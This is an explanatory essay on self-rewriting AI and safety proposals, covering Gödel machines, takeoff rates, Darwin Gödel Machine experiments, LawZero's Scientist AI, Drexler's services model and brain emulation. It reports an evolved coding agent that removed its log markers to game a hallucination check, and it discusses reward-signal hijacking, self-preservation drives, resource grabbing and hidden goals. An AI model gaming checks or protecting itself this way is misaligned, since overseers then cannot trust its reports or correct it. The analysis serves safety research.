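Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed an agent that can rewrite its own code. A Gödel machine runs two programs side by side. One deals with the environment and can be any ordinary learning method, while the other searches for proofs. The proof searcher starts from axioms that describe the machine's hardware, its initial code, whatever its builders know about the environment, and its utility function, the formula that scores outcomes. It looks for new code and a proof that switching to that code now has higher expected utility than leaving the old code in place. When it finds both, the machine switches. The new code can replace any part of the machine, including the proof searcher.

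A machine that keeps its old code can go on searching for something better. A proof that it should switch therefore also shows that switching beats waiting, and Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite is globally optimal if the axioms are consistent. This guarantee holds only relative to the axioms, utility function and search method that the machine starts with. The machine must also pass up any improvement whose benefit it cannot prove. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, every consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.

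The bigger practical problem is how long the search takes. The machine tries short programs that generate proofs, and gives each a share of its time that shrinks with the program's length. If the programming language has ten instructions, a nine-instruction program gets a billionth of the total. Even if that program needs only 1,000 steps to produce the right proof, the search will take about a trillion steps, and each extra instruction in the program makes it ten times longer. Schmidhuber points out that the machine could speed this up by rewriting its own proof searcher, but it has to use the original, slow search to find the first proof that justifies such a rewrite.

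Some rewrites are easy to justify. If a subroutine can run twice as fast and return the same answers, the machine can prove that the change is worthwhile without working out its exact value. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives a harder case. Even a seemingly useful addition, such as an extra testing tool, may confuse a coding agent, depending on how its language model was trained and what task it faces. No one knows how to write axioms from which a machine could prove whether the tool would help.

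### Returns on reinvested thinking

Even if a machine can find one worthwhile rewrite, the speed of takeoff depends on how many more that rewrite makes possible. Yudkowsky measures this with a number from nuclear physics, k. In a pile of uranium, k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. For an AI, it is the amount of further improvement that comes from reinvesting one unit of improvement. If k stays constant, a first unit leads to

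total = 1 + k + k² + k³ + …

When k is below 1, the total approaches 1/(1 − k).

| k | Total after 5 further rounds | After 10 | After 50 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.97 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 4.7 | 6.9 | 9.95 | 10 |
| 1.0 | 6 | 11 | 51 | None |
| 1.1 | 7.7 | 18.5 | 1,281 | None |

At k = 0.5, self-improvement doubles the gain that people made by hand. At 0.9 it multiplies the gain by ten, at 0.99 by a hundred, and above 1 the total grows without limit. When k is near 1, small errors in estimating it therefore lead to very different forecasts.

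In practice k would probably change along the way, so a machine could start out explosively and still stall. If k starts at 1.5 and falls by 10% each round, the gains grow for four rounds, shrink from the fifth, and add up to just under 20.

The length of each round of improvement also matters. In the first man-made chain reaction, in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was that slow because 0.6% of the neutrons emerged after a delay. With the same k and no delay, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. Doubling takes about 1,155 generations either way, but each generation is much shorter without the delay. An AI that has to wait for a new chip factory before each improvement resembles the slow reaction, while one that can edit its code or rent more servers resembles the fast one. In Yudkowsky's fast scenario, an AI uses up these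 quick gains first, which makes it capable enough to design and build much better hardware.

Yudkowsky gives arguments for three ranges of k. The argument for a low k is that most search problems need exponentially more computation for linear improvements in performance. If a million units of work yield a gain of 6, the base-10 logarithm of a million, then reinvesting that gain raises the total to only 6.000003. The argument for a k slightly above 1 is that the world economy, which is full of intelligent people reinvesting their discoveries, has grown roughly exponentially for decades.

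Yudkowsky leans towards a high k. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it did from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so intelligence does not seem to become exponentially harder to improve. An AI could also use its discoveries to make its own brain bigger or faster, which people have never been able to do.

He calls this account of evolution "incredibly oversimplified". The evidence from chess computers is mixed. A given chess program gets only steadily stronger as its computing power grows exponentially, which suggests a low k, but chess algorithms had recently improved much faster than chess hardware. None of this evidence measures k for a program that edits itself.

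### Insight or accumulated knowledge

Yudkowsky roughly attributes the middle position, with k just above 1, to Hanson. In their 2008 debate, published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that improves its tools, uses the better tools to improve them again, and keeps the results to itself until it can take over most industries. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw by 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated hypertext, video conferencing and the first computer mouse the public had seen. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Its tools had not made it radically productive, even at improving those tools.

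Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually build up across a large community of makers and users. He thought the same was true of minds. Around 1980 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built EURISKO, a program that could modify its own rules of thumb, including its rules for finding new rules. It made some striking discoveries and then ran out of useful changes. Lenat decided it knew too little and started Cyc, a project to enter common-sense facts by hand. Hanson agreed with him that ability comes mostly from accumulated content and that people overrate architecture, the general design of a mind. If so, a program that rewrote its planner would gain little, because it would still have to learn almost everything else.

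Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was incomplete because the team's inventions gave the staff better tools but did not improve their brains, whereas an AI's discoveries could improve the AI itself. Hanson did not see why this would give AIs more of a cumulative advantage than a team of people with good tools.

Yudkowsky also denied that Cyc held much knowledge. His test was to replace every English word in a program with a random string and see what the program could still do. A chess program would play just as well. Cyc would still manipulate its statements about cats, but nothing in it would connect them to actual cats. On this view, the important part of a mind is the machinery that acquires content, and a better design could acquire content much faster.

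Later AI supports part of each position. Language models owe much of their ability to an enormous amount of human writing, as Hanson would have expected. But a fairly short training program extracted the knowledge from that text, without anyone typing it in as rules, which is closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind. A clean reasoner that could read might absorb existing knowledge quickly, as Bostrom suggested, and would slow down mainly where it needed facts nobody had discovered yet.

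### A goal that people can read

The safety argument for a clean reasoner is that its builders can read its goal and the machine has a reason to keep it. A Gödel machine may change its utility function only after proving that the new function is better by the standard of the old one. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about any agent that judges actions by their expected results. An agent that wants to maximize paperclips will not edit itself to want something else, because fewer paperclips would then exist. An agent with good values would keep them for the same reason. Builders would have to get the goal right only once, because the machine would protect it through every rewrite.

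The machine would protect a mistake just as reliably, and one of Schmidhuber's examples shows how a mistake could get in. He writes an axiom that adds 3 to the machine's total reward whenever two particular input bits are both 1. The builders might connect those bits to a sensor that detects finished work, but the axiom refers only to the bits. If the machine found an easier way to make its surroundings send that signal, it could prove that it should use that method. Schmidhuber also describes environments, which he calls uninteresting, where the most rewarding policy is to repeat one pleasure-triggering action forever, as fast as possible. There the machine may delete most of its own software, including the proof searcher. Any machine that gained control of its own reward signal would be in such an environment.

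A literal goal can also lead to plans that nobody specified. In another of Schmidhuber's examples, a machine with a 100-year life proves that it will collect more reward if it first spends ten years building faster hardware out of the physical resources around it. Such a plan would make sense for almost any goal. Yudkowsky calls this tendency instrumental convergence. Because of it, a machine with no hostile aim could still harm people by using the matter and energy they depend on.

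Builders could instead try to write down what people care about. Yudkowsky argues that no short program could capture this, even if people had perfect knowledge and unlimited time to reflect on what they wanted. Happiness, freedom, beauty and justice do not reduce to one another or to a simpler principle, so a command such as "make people happy" leaves most of them out.

Stronger optimisation makes omissions from a goal more harmful. Suppose a program plans every hour of a person's week and scores each plan on sleep, exercise and paid work, but not friendship. A weak planner that makes only a few changes to the person's existing week will keep most evenings with friends, but one that finds the highest-scoring week will remove them all, because spending that time on any scored activity would raise the score.

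Yudkowsky thinks that people could in principle transfer their values to an AI, though with great difficulty. Proofs would not help with this, because they can show that new code serves the formula but not that the formula matches what people want.

### The Löb obstacle

Even with a perfect goal, a machine that acts on proofs has trouble trusting its successors, as Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described in 2013. It cannot foresee everything a more capable successor will do, so it needs a general guarantee that any action the successor proves safe really is safe. If the two use the same axioms, the machine has to prove that whatever its own axioms prove is true. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, rules this out. If a set of axioms can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", it can already prove the statement itself. Axioms that could prove this about every statement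 could therefore prove every statement, including 0 = 1. A consistent machine can trust such a successor only about conclusions it has already reached on its own, which defeats the purpose of building a more capable one.

The machine could give its successor weaker axioms, since a stronger system can prove that a weaker one is sound. But then each generation can prove less than the one before, and a machine that starts with 100 levels of trust runs out after 100 rewrites. Schmidhuber says that a proof in favour of one rewrite automatically covers all the later rewrites that follow from it. That is true of any proof the machine finds, but the Löb obstacle gives reason to expect that it often won't find one for a far-reaching rewrite. The problem doesn't affect small changes, because the machine can prove that a faster subroutine gives the same answers without assuming that everything its axioms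 prove is true.

Schmidhuber also notes that real hardware makes errors, so a realistic machine would have to rely on probabilities instead of certainty. This eases the logical difficulty but weakens the safety argument. If each rewrite has an independent 0.1% chance of damaging the goal, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 rewrites will damage it.

### Testing in place of proof

The strongest AI systems of 2026 are trained neural networks, and no Gödel machine has come close to general intelligence. Researchers have kept the idea of a program that edits itself, but they mostly rely on tests, rather than proofs, to show that an edit is an improvement.

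*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) stays closest to the original Gödel machine. Its system accepts a change only when test results meet a statistical standard, and it limits the risk of error over the whole series of changes. Limiting the risk for each change separately would not be enough. If a system tests 100 useless changes and has a 5% chance of wrongly accepting each one, it has a 99.4% chance of accepting at least one.

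The Darwin Gödel Machine drops guarantees altogether. Zhang and colleagues started with a single coding agent, which consisted of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a short program that let it run commands and edit files. The language model stayed fixed, and only the program around it could change. They ran 80 rounds, each with four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
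2. A separate language model reads the logs of the parent's failures and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent writes the improvement into a copy of its own code, which becomes its child.
4. The system tests the child on coding tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

Agents with high scores and few children are more likely to be chosen as parents. An agent that solved half its tasks has a selection weight of 0.5 if it has no children and 0.1 if it has four. One that solved a fifth of its tasks and has no children gets about 0.05, so weak agents can still be chosen. This mattered because the best agent's line of descent included two agents that scored worse than their parents.

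Zhang and colleagues used two benchmarks, SWE-bench (real problems from open-source Python projects) and Polyglot (exercises in several programming languages). They also ran versions of the system with one feature removed or changed.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (subset) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
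| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, modifies only the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The highest-scoring agents had learned to view and edit parts of files instead of whole files, and to make several attempts at a problem and choose the best one.

The third row is the most informative about takeoff. The starting agent, which never got better at making changes, still produced 19 of the 30 points gained on SWE-bench. The other 11 points came from improved agents making better changes, which is the loop Good's argument depends on. The loop worked, but ordinary trial and error contributed more. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks.

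The problem of literal goals reappeared in testing. In a separate experiment, the researchers tried to evolve an agent that would stop inventing the results of tools it had not used. Their scoring program detected these inventions using special markers that the agent's code wrote into its logs. After two modifications, one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. The researchers had hidden the scoring code from the agents, and they report that this kind of gaming was more common when they did not hide it.

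### The successors of 2026

The Darwin Gödel Machine could not edit the procedure that proposed its improvements. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made that procedure part of the editable program. They let the system evolve on two tasks, predicting which research papers a conference would accept and designing rewards for a simulated robot. They then froze the resulting improvement procedure and applied it to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. In 50 rounds it produced agents with a median accuracy of 63%, while the original procedure typically produced agents that scored zero.

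This is direct evidence that a system can get better at improving agents. But part of the gain probably came from learning the required answer format, which had kept the original agent's score at zero. After 200 rounds of the full system, the head start had nearly disappeared. The experienced system scored 64% and one starting from scratch scored 61%, which was not a statistically significant difference. The researchers say their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

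In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave the agent better evidence for each edit. Most earlier systems analyzed one failure at a time, but theirs could also compare an agent's attempts at several tasks, or two agents' attempts at the same task. With a small open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the score rose from 50.8% to 93.3% on Polyglot and from 68.3% to 78.3% on a subset of SWE-bench. They note that no edit is guaranteed to be correct.

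In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) introduced ELITE, a system that improves a coding agent without using task scores. ELITE writes seven variants of the same agent, reads their code, and combines the compatible improvements into one child. Automatic checks confirm only that the child runs properly. The researchers compared ELITE with the Darwin Gödel Machine and with the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses parents by how well their descendants perform. Those two systems used scores on a subset of SWE-bench Pro to guide their changes, and all three used the same DeepSeek model.

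| System | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |

The two systems that relied on test scores did slightly better on the benchmark that guided them and gained almost nothing on the others. Much of what they learned seems to have been specific to that benchmark. But gains can carry over to other benchmarks. In the 2025 experiment, the agent that evolved on SWE-bench also doubled the starting agent's score on Polyglot.

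ELITE has one of the clean reasoner's advantages, since it can judge a change by reading the code. But reading is much less reliable than proof. Among the first seven variants in one run, six solved between 77% and 83% of the tasks and the other solved 3%. Later in the same run, two of the combined agents that passed the checks scored worse than the agents they replaced.

The gains in that run also shrank quickly. The first accepted change raised the score from 60% to 81.7%, and the next four together added five points. Scores are a poor measure of k because they cannot rise above 100%, but a k well below 1 would produce the same pattern. The gains probably shrank partly because all these systems leave the language model fixed, and better tools can get only so much out of it. Zhang and colleagues suggested in 2025 that such a system might eventually rewrite the program that trains its model,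 but did not try it because training is expensive.

The fixed model also limits what people can learn from reading the code. They can inspect every change to the agent's tools and workflow, but most of its knowledge, and whatever motives it has, are in the model's weights. Even a correct proof about the code around the model would show little about what the agent will do.

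## A clean reasoner without goals of its own

Much of the danger in a self-rewriting reasoner comes from its goal. Its builders may get the goal wrong, and the machine then has reason to protect it. Some researchers therefore want to build highly capable systems that have no goals. Such a system would be deliberately unlike people and animals, which all want things.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed a detailed design of this kind, the Scientist AI. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, then founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build it. He and his colleagues think an AI needs three things to be a dangerous agent: intelligence, ways of acting on the world, and a preference for some outcomes over others. The Scientist AI would be as intelligent as possible, but it could act only by giving probabilities and would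 have no preferences.

"Preference" has a technical meaning here. A program that learns to label photographs by fitting its training examples has no preference between "cat" and "dog", but it would have one if its builders counted mistakes about cats double.

### Explaining data and answering questions

The Scientist AI has two parts. A world model proposes theories that would explain the data and gives each one a probability. An inference machine takes a question and estimates the probability of an answer by averaging over those theories. A theory's probability depends on how short it is and how well it fits:

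probability of theory ∝ 2^(−length in bits) × probability of the data if the theory is true

Suppose theory A about a new drug is three bits shorter than theory B, so it starts with eight times the weight. The trial results are four times as probable under B, so A ends up twice as probable as B, with a probability of 2/3 to B's 1/3. If A gives the drug a 90% chance of being safe and B gives it 30%, the weighted average is 70%. A program that kept only its best theory would answer 90%. Bengio and his colleagues want the answers to be calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the statements given a probability of 70% should turn out to be true.

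AIXI weights its hypotheses by length in the same way, but unlike the Scientist AI, it also has a reward and searches for the best action.

The design is only partly a clean reasoner. People could read its theories, which are written in ordinary or formal language. But exact averaging takes far too much computation, so the inference machine is a neural network. Nobody could follow every step the network takes to produce a number. Bengio and colleagues compare it to a physicist who knows the equations for flowing water but judges everyday splashes by intuition. They hope users will be able to ask for a more detailed justification of any part of an answer.

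Most of the training data would be human writing, which mixes facts with errors and lies. The builders would label almost all of it as claims that somebody made, and use a separate factual form for measurements, proofs and the outputs of programs. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, imagine that someone floods the internet with the sentence "the Earth is flat". An ordinary language model would become more likely to repeat it, while the Scientist AI would only learn more about the people who write such things. To explain their posts, it would have to estimate whether the Earth is flat. Users would ask questions in the factual form to get an estimate of what is true instead of what a person would say.

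### Why it should not try to survive

Bengio and colleagues expect AI systems to acquire a drive for self-preservation in two main ways. One is instrumental convergence, since staying switched on helps with almost any goal. The other is imitation, since a system that imitates people may pick up their wish to survive. The Scientist AI has no goal that survival would serve, and its builders would train it to explain human behaviour without imitating it.

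This works only if training doesn't accidentally create a goal. LawZero's main safeguard is consequence invariance, a rule that training compares predictions with a fixed set of data and never rewards the effects of an answer. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains why with the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil and has to predict the team's result. The player can predict accurately by saying Brazil will lose and then playing badly. A predictor could learn a similar trick if its builders rewarded forecasts that came true after release, or kept whichever version had the best record.

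Some forecasts are self-fulfilling whatever the predictor's motive. Suppose a forecast of a 5% chance of a bank run keeps customers calm, while a forecast of 90% makes them rush to withdraw their money. Either forecast would be accurate once published, so a predictor that secretly preferred one outcome could choose the forecast that leads to it. To prevent this, the builders would ask it hypothetical questions, such as "What would the probability be if you answered 5%?" Ordinary code would then apply a written rule to choose between the forecasts that would be accurate if published. Fornasiere and colleagues say that getting accurate answers to such hypothetical questions is still an open problem.

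The predictor would also keep no memory from one question to the next, which makes long plans harder. It would have no drive to learn more. If two theories fit the evidence equally well, it would average their predictions rather than look for an experiment to decide between them.

### Could a goal appear by accident?

A neural network might still develop a goal that nobody rewarded. The 2025 proposal gives two reasons to think this unlikely. A theory that includes a hidden goal is longer, which lowers its starting weight, and planning a takeover would use computation that the network needs for its predictions. But the extra length may be small. A system that predicts people has to model how they plan, so it may already contain most of the machinery an agent needs, and a few more bits might be enough to give that machinery a goal.

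Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) make a more formal argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their design includes a guardrail, code that checks each answer before releasing it. The code uses the predictor to estimate how much releasing the answer would raise the chance of certain harms, compared with giving no answer. In one of LawZero's examples, a user asks whether a recipe would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would, but also a 30% chance that releasing this number would lead to harm, so the code withholds the answer.

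To cause a serious harm that takes many steps, a predictor would have to misjudge the danger again and again in a coordinated way. The 2026 theorem limits the chance that training produces such a predictor:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained, randomly initialised ones with similar scores on the training objective. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R is one in a trillion and C is 1,000, the chance is at most one in a billion. If C is a trillion, the limit is 1 and the theorem provides no useful guarantee.

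The case for a small R is that coordinated mistakes are rare. Bengio and colleagues imagine a mental-health chatbot that causes serious harm only if its guardrail wrongly approves 100 messages to each of 100 users. If each mistake had a 1% chance and all were independent, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. Real mistakes would probably be far from independent, because a single blind spot, such as a failure to recognise slow manipulation, could produce all 10,000.

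They also acknowledge that nobody can directly calculate R or C in practice. Researchers could train many predictors and search for dangerous ones, which might show that R is too large but could not prove that it is small. The theorem follows from a limit on C with a little algebra, so most of the safety case depends on assuming that limit, and nobody has tested this assumption about training on a real system.

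### What LawZero had built by late 2026

LawZero had not demonstrated a working Scientist AI by late 2026. In March, Fornasiere and colleagues described the work as under way, with tests of each component at increasing scale. The July paper lists requirements for the process of separating facts from claims but does not give a finished algorithm. Later that month, LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia had donated computing resources to train and evaluate the core components. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November, LawZero launched with $40 million from philanthropic backers and plans to demonstrate its first products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for other companies' AI systems.

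In November, LawZero's research page also featured an experiment on existing language models. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it read one sentence, then asked which sentence they had disturbed. Models from three families could identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. A model that can detect such changes might work out that it is in training, which matters for safety testing. The result is not evidence that the Scientist AI works.

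The first guardrail may not provide that evidence either. The 2025 plan was to adapt an existing language model for an early version and train the full system from scratch later. An adapted model would already have learned to imitate people, which is one of the things the full design is meant to avoid. A successful product in 2027 could therefore leave the main safety claim untested.

### Services instead of a single mind

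Bengio would keep the AI's knowledge general and remove its preferences, whereas Drexler would limit its tasks. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler argues that advanced AI could be a growing collection of services, each doing a bounded job with limited time and resources. One service might translate documents, another might design circuits, and others would develop and test new services. Together they could match the abilities of a superintelligent agent, including in AI research, without any one of them having long-term aims for the world.

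Drexler thinks safety researchers tend to overlook this possibility because they assume advanced AI must resemble an animal. An animal learns and acts in a single body, and evolution shaped it to survive and reproduce. Developers build software to do particular jobs and keep the versions that do them well. They can train a system in one place, run copies elsewhere and delete the copies when the work is done, and none of this requires the system to care about its own future.

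Drexler regards the "rational agent" as an idealised human, so starting from that model instead of the animal does not avoid the problem. Researchers who use it have already assumed that an AI has a person's lasting desires, so they will naturally conclude that a capable AI would protect itself and seek resources. In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and his colleagues similarly complain that AI developers have followed human cognition as a model and so pursued intelligence and agency together.

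Drexler's argument shows that capable AI does not have to be an agent, but not that people will choose to build non-agents. Leading AI companies are working on general-purpose agents. Separate services can also combine into an agent. A forecasting service, a planning service and a program that places orders could together run a trading business, with a goal that none of the parts has. Benson-Tilsen similarly doubts that a system can have large effects on the world without in some sense trying to.

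### Proving safety against a model of the world

A world model could also make it possible to prove that an AI is safe. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Bengio, proposed this in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their approach needs a mathematical model of how the AI affects its surroundings, a precise statement of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that, if the model is right, the AI will stay within those limits.

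For an insulin pump, the model would describe how doses change a patient's blood sugar. The safety statement might be that the daily chance of a dangerous low stays below one in a million, and the verifier would have to prove this about the pump's software. If the model left out the effect of exercise, the proof would still be valid, but the patient could collapse after a run. Better proof-finding methods would not fix this, because the error is in the model. The problem is much worse for an AI that advises governments, since nobody knows how to write a comparable model of a whole society.

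Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency backed Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme to develop tools for this approach. LawZero's 2026 theorem belongs to the same line of work. It covers a much more general system than a pump but guarantees less, because it bounds the chance that training goes wrong and does not certify any particular predictor. It also measures danger by what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the training data, so it does not cover hazards for which the data contain no evidence.

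### Would a question-answering system slow takeoff?

If an AI only answers questions, people have to carry out each step of research themselves. How much this slows research depends on how long the other steps take. Suppose a round of AI research takes five days to think up, one day for a person to check and launch, and four days to run on computers. An AI that did the thinking almost instantly would cut the round from ten days to five. An agent that also did the checking and launching would cut it only slightly further, to four.

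If the computer run took an hour instead of four days, a round would take 25 hours with the question-answering system and one hour with the agent. The agent could also run thousands of rounds at once, while the number of rounds with the question-answering system would be limited by how many people the laboratory had to check them. Human involvement would therefore slow software research with short experiments much more than research that depends on long training runs or new factories.

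Bengio and his colleagues want their Scientist AI to speed up research. Their 2025 plan includes a program that would propose the experiments likely to reduce uncertainty most, which people would then carry out or simulate. They also want to use the Scientist AI to find out whether safe superintelligence is possible and, if so, how to build it. They consider an agent with its own aims too dangerous for this work because it might put hidden flaws into its successor's code. In Bostrom's terms, a Scientist AI would add to optimisation power much as an agent would, but with a delay while people act on its answers. Companies in a race would have reason to shorten that delay by approving suggestions without reading them, or by letting a program approve them.

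A fast takeoff might be less dangerous with this design. Bengio and colleagues expect more computing power to bring the predictor closer to the right probabilities, making it safer as it becomes more capable. They expect agents to become less safe, because more capable agents are better at exploiting mistakes in their goals. But more computing power would reduce only the dangers that come from the predictor's own errors. A more accurate predictor would also be more useful to someone designing a weapon, and governments would still have little time to respond to what it made possible.

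### Turning answers into actions

Critics object that anyone could turn such a predictor into an agent. A short program would repeatedly query the predictor for the action most likely to achieve a goal, carry out that action and add the result to the next query. The whole system would then act on the user's preferences, even though the predictor would still have none of its own. Bengio and his colleagues accepted this in 2025. They proposed using another copy of the Scientist AI to block dangerous requests, and said that laws, treaties and security around the system would also be necessary.

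Bengio has since decided to build an agent. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, recorded in April 2026, he said that businesses want agents and that his team could make one from the predictor with the same kind of safety guarantee. The agent would estimate how likely each action is to meet both the user's goal and a safety goal.

The main risk, which Bengio himself described, is that a search for good actions also finds the predictor's mistakes. Suppose the predictor wrongly approves one dangerous plan in 10,000. Someone who submits ten dangerous plans has about a 0.1% chance of getting one approved, but a program that tries a million will get about 100 approved. If some of those plans serve the user's goal better than any safe plan, the program will choose one of them.

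His answer is that the predictor would also estimate how reliable each of its probabilities is, and the system would reject any action for which that estimate was poor. This would catch mistakes that the predictor has some sign of, but a blind spot could affect both the probability and the estimate of its reliability. The theorem does not settle whether agents built on the predictor would be safe, which the July paper leaves to future work. The paper also warns that the risks of many answers, each acceptable on its own, could add up to an unacceptable total, and says developers would have to check for this separately.

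The lack of preferences is a drawback here too. LawZero says its training produces neither a flatterer nor a schemer, but not a saint either. The predictor could estimate whether an action breaks a moral principle without having any motive to uphold that principle. Someone who stole the system and removed the guardrail could use it to get expert advice on causing harm.

### Goal-directed search and competition from agents

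Another objection is that strong reasoning may itself require goals. There are too many possible explanations to check them all, so a good reasoner has to decide which ideas to pursue, which calculations to run and which sources to consult. These decisions look a lot like planning. If they are planning, developers who build a powerful enough predictor may end up with an agent inside it.

LawZero's reply is to have one component propose explanations and lines of argument, while a separate, neutral estimator decides how probable each statement is. Fornasiere and colleagues say that the proposing component may even produce misleading or self-serving arguments, provided the estimator can judge them fairly. They compare this to proof systems in mathematics and computing, where a simple checker makes it possible to use a powerful prover's work without trusting the prover. When the system chooses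 a tool, such as a database search, its builders would count the choice as successful only if it improved the predictions.

The comparison with proofs is encouraging for mathematics, where a proof may take a long search to find but be easy to check. It is less encouraging for a question such as whether a new policy will cause a war, because judging the argument may be as hard as producing it. A powerful search for persuasive arguments could then find some that the estimator wrongly accepts, just as a search for actions could find plans that it wrongly approves. Bengio and his colleagues also concede in the 2026 paper that the network may have knowledge or goals that never appear in its written explanations. They rely on the theorem to show that a dangerous hidden goal is unlikely, so this reply depends on their assumptions about C and R.

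Even a safe predictor might make little difference if agents outcompeted it. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, reports critics' concern that the Scientist AI could arrive too late to matter, because leading models are improving so fast and cost so much to match. Bengio answers that his team can reuse the data and most of the methods behind today's models, so the work should not take a decade. A guardrail could also be useful before the full system exists, because it would make other companies' agents safer without replacing them.

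Bengio and colleagues add that a complete system could still search, use tools and run experiments, while ordinary code directs these activities and the predictor only estimates probabilities. But they rule out training the predictor on the results of its own actions, since that would reward it for its effects on the world. Companies improve their agents partly through this kind of trial and error. If the most valuable work requires such trial and error, LawZero would have to accept a less capable system or give up the condition its safety argument depends on.

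## Copying a human brain, or borrowing parts of its design

LawZero wants to build a capable AI without human drives, whereas whole brain emulation would keep them. Supporters of emulation hope that a copy of a kind and sensible person would be a kind and sensible AI, without anyone having to define those words. Bostrom ranks brain-inspired AI, which borrows only some of the brain's principles, as the least safe of the main designs. Emulation depends on much of the same science, so a laboratory that sets out to build an emulation might end up with brain-inspired AI instead.

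### What an emulation requires

Convincingly imitating a person is different from emulating their brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could write in that person's style, but if asked about a childhood event missing from the diary, it would probably make something up. An emulation would reproduce the brain processes that led to the diary, so it would either remember the event or report that it had no such memory.

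The first step in copying a brain is to scan it. Researchers preserve a dead brain with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, the connections through which neurons signal to one another. Images of a whole human brain at 10-nanometre resolution would fill more than two billion one-terabyte drives.

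The second step is to interpret the scan. The scan shows which neurons connect but reveals much less about how they affect one another. A working model needs rules for how each neuron responds to its inputs within milliseconds, and for how synapses change over hours and weeks as the person learns. According to a 2026 memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, the fast rules are probably within reach and the slow ones are the main uncertainty. Researchers cannot watch synapses change in enough detail in an intact brain, because the methods that show such detail destroy the tissue. An emulation without the slow rules might behave plausibly for a few minutes, but it could not form new memories.

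The third step is running the model. The memo estimates that one emulation at normal human speed would need between 10,000 and 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, mostly to hold the state of all the synapses in memory. Running it on 20,000 chips would cost about $40,000 an hour.

Brain-inspired AI avoids most of this work. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, points out that it takes more conceptual understanding of the brain than copying one does, but less detailed knowledge. Engineers who discovered how brains store memories could use the method in a new system without reading anyone's memories. They could substitute their own algorithms for the parts of the brain they didn't understand.

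### How far the research has got

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Their survey shows that progress on emulating large brains is still far behind progress on small ones.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | About 300 | Complete, for several individuals | Reproduce some basic behaviours |
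| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Complete | Predict some neural responses in feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain, mostly uncorrected | Cover parts of the cortex |
| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, about a millionth of the brain, mostly uncorrected | Simplified tests of computing capacity |

The most encouraging result comes from the fly. Shiu and colleagues built a model of more than 127,000 fly neurons from the wiring map and had to fit only one number, the overall strength of a synapse. They tuned that number on the circuit that makes a fly extend its mouthpart when it tastes sugar. The model made successful predictions even though it left out most of the brain's chemical signalling, so the wiring alone must carry a good deal of information. The worm is a reason for caution, because scientists have had its wiring map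 since 1986 and nobody has yet emulated it faithfully.

The cost of mapping a brain has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm map to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion. Correcting the software's tracing has been the most expensive part. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate for a mouse brain of $200–300 million for the images and $7–21 billion for the corrections. Newer AI tracing methods make far fewer errors, and Zanichelli and colleagues think these methods have brought the cost of correction down to about that of imaging. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that a human emulation is "likely a few decades" away.

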